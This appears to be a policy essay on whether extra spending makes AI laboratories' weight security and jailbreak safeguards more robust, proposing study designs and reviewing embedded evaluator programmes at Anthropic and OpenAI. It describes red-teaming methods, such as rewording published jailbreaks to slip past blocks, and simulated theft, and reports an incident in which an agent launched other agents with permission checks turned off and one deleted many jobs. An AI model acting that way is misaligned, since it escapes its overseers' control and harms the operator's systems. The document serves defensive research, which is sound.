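*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) compares 18 studies of particular security measures, 11 of them from industry. The most effective measure was reducing the ways into a system, for example by turning off unneeded services. Installing security updates quickly came second. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, firms that hardened their systems by reducing the ways in were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Firms with tighter control of powerful accounts, the next best measure in that data, were 2.92 times less likely to do so.

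Some of that difference probably reflects better management in general. After an attack, 69 per cent of firms that used multifactor authentication paid a ransom, compared with 81 per cent of firms without it, even though multifactor authentication does nothing to restore locked files. Few of the 18 studies were designed to separate the effect of a precaution from the habits of the firms that adopt it.

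How well a firm carries out a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. Microsoft found that multifactor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99 per cent. But when Marsh compared 11 measures across whole organisations, multifactor authentication was linked to the smallest reduction in claims. One possible reason is that companies leave some accounts unprotected, and an attacker needs only one. Anthropic's contractor incident fits this pattern, because a key held by a supplier gave access to a model that Anthropic restricted elsewhere.

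Security measures may also explain little of the difference between firms. A study of web hosting companies found that size, measured by the number of addresses and domains a company managed, accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. Security could still have stopped many attacks, because if every company had equally good security, it would explain none of the differences between them.

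These studies mostly count precautions, not spending. The most effective measures were routine work that an IT team can do using free public guidance, which suggests that staff time matters more than buying products. *Three security invariants could prevent 65% of breaches* (2025), a practitioner's account published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains why the return on such work is hard to measure. Security teams can count the flaws they fix, but breaches usually happen somewhere they had not secured. The account also describes security chiefs explaining after a breach that they had resources only for the top risks.

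The results are more relevant to the criminals a laboratory faces than to spies. Most insurance claims come from attackers who want money and can move on to an easier victim, whereas a state that wants a particular model has few alternatives. Google found that confirming a login on a user's own device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with deceptive messages but only 76 per cent of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks succeeded about four times as often. This comparison concerns ordinary email accounts, and no study in the review measured how well a company resists an intelligence agency's top-priority operation.

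### What outsiders can check about Anthropic's weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the most detailed public accounts of how a laboratory protects its weights. Anthropic uses two-person approval, limits on outgoing data and lists of approved programs. It also requires hardware security keys, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The company divides its network into separate zones and monitors it for unusual activity.

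Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections already listed some of these measures: limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and control over the software on staff devices. The longer list in 2026 could mean that Anthropic has added protections, or only that it now describes them more fully.

According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. As the company rents computers from more providers, some less secure than others, attackers get more places to try. Models are also improving faster than defences. Security spending could therefore grow without making the weights any safer.

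A list of controls helps readers see whether a company has forgotten something obvious. But the studies of ordinary firms suggest that the quality of a control matters more than its presence. If so, readers most need the caveats that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for withholding them, since a public list of weaknesses would help thieves.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by how many embarrassing facts the company chose to disclose, provided it had not left out the worst ones. To check the report for omissions, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and some staff messages, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging the conflict of interest. The model could catch a contradiction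 between the draft and an internal document, but it is not an independent auditor and can't find a theft that left no record.

An outside tester from METR spent three weeks attacking a related defence, Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Assessors with access inside a laboratory could test weight protection in the same way, and would learn far more than readers of a public list.

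Another incident in the August report shows that Anthropic could miss what agents did on its own systems. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents only because the jobs disappeared. If an agent had copied files instead, nothing would have been missing to alert anyone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the permission checks, but monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

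## Studies that could show whether resources improve robustness

Many defences work, but nobody has measured how much protection a laboratory gets for a given amount of extra effort. To measure this, researchers would have to estimate how much more an attacker would need to spend to get past a laboratory's defences if the laboratory added a given amount of money, staff or computing power to them and nothing else changed.

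Comparing laboratories can't by itself show whether resources improve robustness, because too much else differs between them. The company with the largest security budget may also have the most skilled engineers, who would have built better defences even with less money. Some models are harder to protect than others. The laboratory with the most capable model also attracts the best attackers and may spend more for that reason, much as hospitals bought more security after suffering breaches. There are only four or five frontier laboratories, too few to separate the effect of spending from these other differences.

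Comparing one laboratory before and after a budget increase removes some of these differences. But the model and the available attacks will also have changed, and the engineers will have gained experience.

### What the missing budget would reveal

UK AISI's experts needed about 42 times as long to jailbreak one leading model as another released six months earlier. Whether that was a good return depends on how much more the developer of the later model spent on defence, which is not public. The standard way to express the return is an elasticity:

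E = ln(attacker cost after ÷ attacker cost before) / ln(defence spending after ÷ defence spending before)

E is roughly the percentage increase in attacker cost for each 1 per cent increase in defence spending. Returns are increasing if E is above 1, because attacker cost then grows faster than defence spending, and diminishing if E is below 1.

If defence spending rose tenfold between the two models, E is 3.74/2.30, so each 1 per cent increase in spending added about 1.6 per cent to attacker time. If spending rose a hundredfold, E is 3.74/4.61, and each 1 per cent increase added about 0.8 per cent. Without knowing the budget, we can't tell whether the test result reflects increasing or diminishing returns. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that spending caused the entire improvement.

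Even with the budget, one attack on each model would not be enough. If an attack is equally likely to succeed in any minute, an observed ratio of 42 between the attack times is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from 1.1 to about 1,600. For a tenfold rise in spending, E could then be anywhere from 0.03 to 3.2. If ten separate testers attacked each model and the average times still differed by a factor of 42, the true ratio would be between 17 and 103 and E between 1.2 and 2.0, which would be good evidence of increasing returns. At the measured speeds, the 20 attacks would take about 72 hours of work in total, though finding 20 suitable testers could be difficult.

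A ratio also doesn't show whether attackers can still afford the attack. At $200 an hour, increasing the expert time needed for a jailbreak from 10 minutes to 7 hours would raise its cost from $33 to $1,400. That exceeds the $1,000 budget RAND assigns to a lone amateur but is well within the $10,000 it assigns to a professional hacker. Studies should therefore report attacker cost in dollars as well as E.

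### Five designs and what each side should expect

| Study | If more resources buy protection | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Test one model with safeguards of different cost | Attacker cost rises with each costlier set | Attacker cost levels off after the cheapest set |
| Add defences to some risk domains before others | Attacker cost rises in each domain after its own upgrade | Upgraded domains do no better than the rest |
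| Spend the same attack budget on every release | Jailbreaks become rarer, especially after large increases in defence spending | Results don't follow spending |
| Use new red teams that have had no contact with the defenders | New teams need longer on each release | Known attacks fail, but new teams succeed as quickly as before |
| Simulate a theft before and after a funded upgrade | The thieves need longer, and staff catch them sooner | The thieves find another way in and take about as long |

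### One model with several sets of safeguards

In the most controlled of these studies, a laboratory would prepare several versions of one model, each with more expensive protection than the last, and randomly assign testers to them. Timm and colleagues recommend defences that could be used for these versions. The cheapest might have only input and output filters. The next could add a monitor that reads the model's hidden reasoning, and the most expensive could also have a classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of danger.

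The laboratory would have to record what each version cost to develop as well as to run, because a filter that is cheap to run, like Anthropic's newer ones, may have taken a lot of research.

Laboratories could automate much of the testing. FAR.AI's 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. On Grok and Gemini, its random attacks succeeded much less often than its expert's, but the two methods ranked ten combinations of model and domain almost identically by weakness (a rank correlation of 0.93). A laboratory could therefore use automated random attacks to find its weakest versions, then ask experts to measure how weak they are.

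This would not work for the best-defended models, because neither method found a universal jailbreak in them. If a version with $5 million of safeguards and another with $50 million both resisted every attack, the extra $45 million would appear to have made no difference. The study needs attacks that succeed at least sometimes against each version. Adaptive attacks might do this, and a study of a few versions of one model could run more of them than FAR.AI could.

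### Upgrading one domain at a time

A laboratory that can't strengthen every domain at once could choose the order by lottery. Suppose it upgrades its chemical safeguards first, and the cost of a universal chemical jailbreak rises from $300 to $3,000. Over the same months, the cost for explosives rises from $300 to $600 without an upgrade. General improvements in the model would explain a doubling, so the upgrade multiplied the attacker's cost by five. If the laboratory tripled its spending on chemical safeguards for this upgrade, E is about 1.5.

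The same design could show which resource is scarce. One domain team might get money for contractors, a second might get two experienced specialists, and a third might get more computing power, with each addition worth the same amount. If the first team can't find anyone to hire while the second makes rapid progress, then staff are the binding constraint, as some people argue.

Two things could distort the comparison. A better chemical filter may also catch some requests about explosives, which would make the upgrade look less effective than it was. If the laboratory moves engineers from explosives to chemistry, the gap between the two domains will exaggerate what new money could do. Leaving any dangerous domain less protected for the sake of a study also raises an ethical problem, which the laboratory could avoid by testing the upgrades on unreleased versions of the model.

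### The same attack budget on every release

FAR.AI plans to test each major new model and to revise its attacks as techniques improve. The revisions keep the test realistic but make later results harder to compare with earlier ones. Testers can solve this by running both the old and new attacks on both the old and new models, then comparing, for example, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak in each case.

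| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | $300 | $3,000 |
| New attacks | $100 | $900 |

The new defences make an attack nine or ten times as expensive, while better techniques cut its cost by about two thirds. Someone who tested each model only with the attacks available at its release would see the cost rise from $300 to $900 and greatly underestimate the defenders' progress. To test both models with the same attacks, the laboratory would have to keep the old model available with its original filters, which companies otherwise adjust all the time.

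Responsible disclosure makes repeated tests harder to interpret. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted report before publication to help them improve their security, so the next releases may resist these attacks because their developers have seen them. Keeping the attacks secret would avoid this problem but leave the weaknesses unfixed. Testers could instead report every attack and then rebuild it in a new form for the next round. Timm and colleagues already adapt published jailbreaks in this way, because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known ones while the underlying technique still works.

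### New red teams for each round

The most experienced testers are not always the best people to measure a laboratory's progress, because as they get better at finding attacks, its defences can seem to have improved less than they have. Davies says the UK AISI team has worked with most of the frontier laboratories over two years, finding attacks and helping to fix them. This work gives testers detailed knowledge of the defences as well as more skill.

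A study could recruit testers with similar experience and no inside knowledge, then randomly assign each to the old model or the new one. Each tester should use only one model, because anyone who tested both would be likely to try on the second whatever worked on the first. Repeating the study in later years would require an agreed definition of similar experience. The specifications for top-level red-teaming that Gekker and colleagues found so cost-effective would help, since they are meant to match testers to particular classes of attacker.

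### Simulated theft

To test how well it protects its model weights, a laboratory could store a file of random numbers of the same size behind the same protections, and hire a team to try to steal it before and after a major security upgrade. A reasonable budget for each attempt would be $1 million, the amount RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. Four attempts before the upgrade and four after would cost about $8 million, a small sum for a frontier laboratory.

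With so few attempts, counting successes would reveal little. If three of the four teams succeeded before the upgrade and one of four afterwards, there would still be a 24 per cent chance of a difference at least that large in the same direction if the upgrade had done nothing. The laboratory would learn more by timing each stage, such as getting into the network, gaining control of a powerful account, reaching the file and copying it out. An upgrade might double the time for one stage and leave the others unchanged, which would also help the laboratory decide where to spend next.

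Only a few managers should know when the exercise takes place, or the defenders will be unusually alert. Suppliers should take part, since the people who got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview went through a contractor. Getting each supplier's permission would take time, and a laboratory might leave out reluctant suppliers, whose security could be the weakest.

Because no one will simulate a top-priority state operation at full scale, testers could start from what such an attacker would probably obtain, such as a working account or an unknown software flaw, and try to beat the remaining layers of defense one at a time. This would show whether each layer holds, although a real intelligence service might find a route the test's designers never considered.

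### What to measure

Attacker cost doesn't measure how quickly a laboratory notices an attack and repairs the weakness. Studies need all of these measures for both jobs of laboratory security.

| Outcome | Safeguards | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's effort | Hours and dollars to find a reliable universal jailbreak | Hours and dollars to copy the dummy file out of the network |
| Time to detection | From the first attempt until the company flags the account | From the first entry until staff identify the intruder |
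| Time to repair | From detection until the jailbreak and close variations fail | From detection until the intruder has lost all access |
| Burden on others | Harmless requests that the safeguards refuse | Research time that staff lose to approvals and isolation |

Faster detection and repair can raise an attacker's costs as much as a stronger filter can. A jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find and works for 20 days costs the attacker $710 per day of access. If the company finds and fixes it in two days, the cost rises to $7,100 per day, the same as if the jailbreak still worked for 20 days but were ten times as expensive to find. A test that measures only the attacker's effort would not measure this improvement.

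This measure works well when attackers need prolonged access, such as a group that wants a model's help throughout a project. It is less useful for theft, because a thief doesn't need to come back after copying the weights. For weight security, detection matters most before the copying ends.

### Results that would count against more investment

The clearest evidence against more investment would be a study in which attacker cost stays flat after a large increase in defence spending, but the study would have to be big enough to detect a real improvement. If spending triples and ten testers attack each version, a flat result would still be consistent with attacker cost having risen by a factor of up to 2.5, which would make E as high as 0.8. Narrowing the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5 would take about 47 independent attacks on each version. Researchers should set the number of attacks, and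 the increase in attacker cost they would count as a success, before they see any results.

Other results would be evidence against particular kinds of spending. If attacks become harder after an upgrade but are as easy as before within a few months, the spending only delayed attackers. If a laboratory gets the same improvement by reorganising its existing staff, it needs better management before a larger budget. If one company's safeguards improve but attackers get the same help from another model, the company may have spent its money well without making the public safer. Researchers could test this by giving testers a dangerous task and letting them choose among all the available models.

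A finding of no improvement at one laboratory might also reflect poor use of the money, or too little time. Timm and colleagues argue that security needs a sufficient period of repeated testing and improvement as well as sufficient investment, so a study that ended three months after a budget increase could miss most of the increase's effect. But supporters of more investment should say in advance how long they would wait, because no result could count against their view if they can always ask for another year.

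### METR's access at Anthropic

Only the laboratories have both the budgets and the systems to run these studies. Results that the public could trust are most likely to come from outsiders working inside the laboratories.

METR has already seen some of the necessary data at Anthropic while studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Its staff spent over eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on training compute and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

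Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published results. It redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It could also publish judgements that were unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

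In November a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Newer terms may leave METR freer to publish. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are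 built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Spending could still be difficult to disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute as an example of what the company considers commercially sensitive. But calculating E requires only the factor by which defence spending rose. METR could confirm, for example, that spending on safeguards had roughly tripled, and publish that alongside the change in attacker cost without disclosing any dollar figures. Competitors would learn little from this about how Anthropic trains its models.

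### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). None of the four has an announced assignment to examine budgets, theft or jailbreaks by customers.

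| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Assesses whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
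| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

METR's test of the monitoring comes closest to the studies described here, because METR could measure how often misbehaviour gets past a monitor, then measure again after OpenAI spends more on it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes related work on whether the reasoning behind a subversion attempt would be detectable.

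OpenAI keeps considerable control over what these assessors can see and publish. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would hamper a study of resources, because staff often know best whether a project stalled for lack of money or people.

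NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a dangerous weakness and need not spoil a study, because assessors can still record when OpenAI received each finding and when the repair worked. The study needs those dates to measure how long repairs take.

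Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as well as on the model. Studying the effect of spending on defences also requires looking beyond the model, because an outsider with an ordinary account can measure how hard a model is to jailbreak but can't see whether an improvement took two engineers a week or fifty engineers a year.

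### Government institutes and disclosure laws

Government institutes can measure the effort an attack takes better than they can measure companies' defence spending. UK AISI has years of data on attack times from the frontier laboratories, so it could calculate E for several companies, without having to name them, if each told it how much its defence spending had changed. An institute could also bring in intelligence staff for a simulated theft, which few private red teams could match. But the committee's experience with Anthropic suggests that a public body with no legal right to the data may have to accept a refusal.

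Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, but that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but not to publish what this costs. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a theft by a foreign state could go unreported. The state will publish incident reports only in anonymous, combined form, so researchers cannot match them with a company's spending.

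A small amendment would make such laws much more useful for research. The state could require each developer to report confidentially, using common definitions, its annual spending on weight security and on safeguards. It could then publish how much each figure had changed since the previous year. Common definitions matter more than exact figures, because without them a company could triple its reported budget by reclassifying existing costs.
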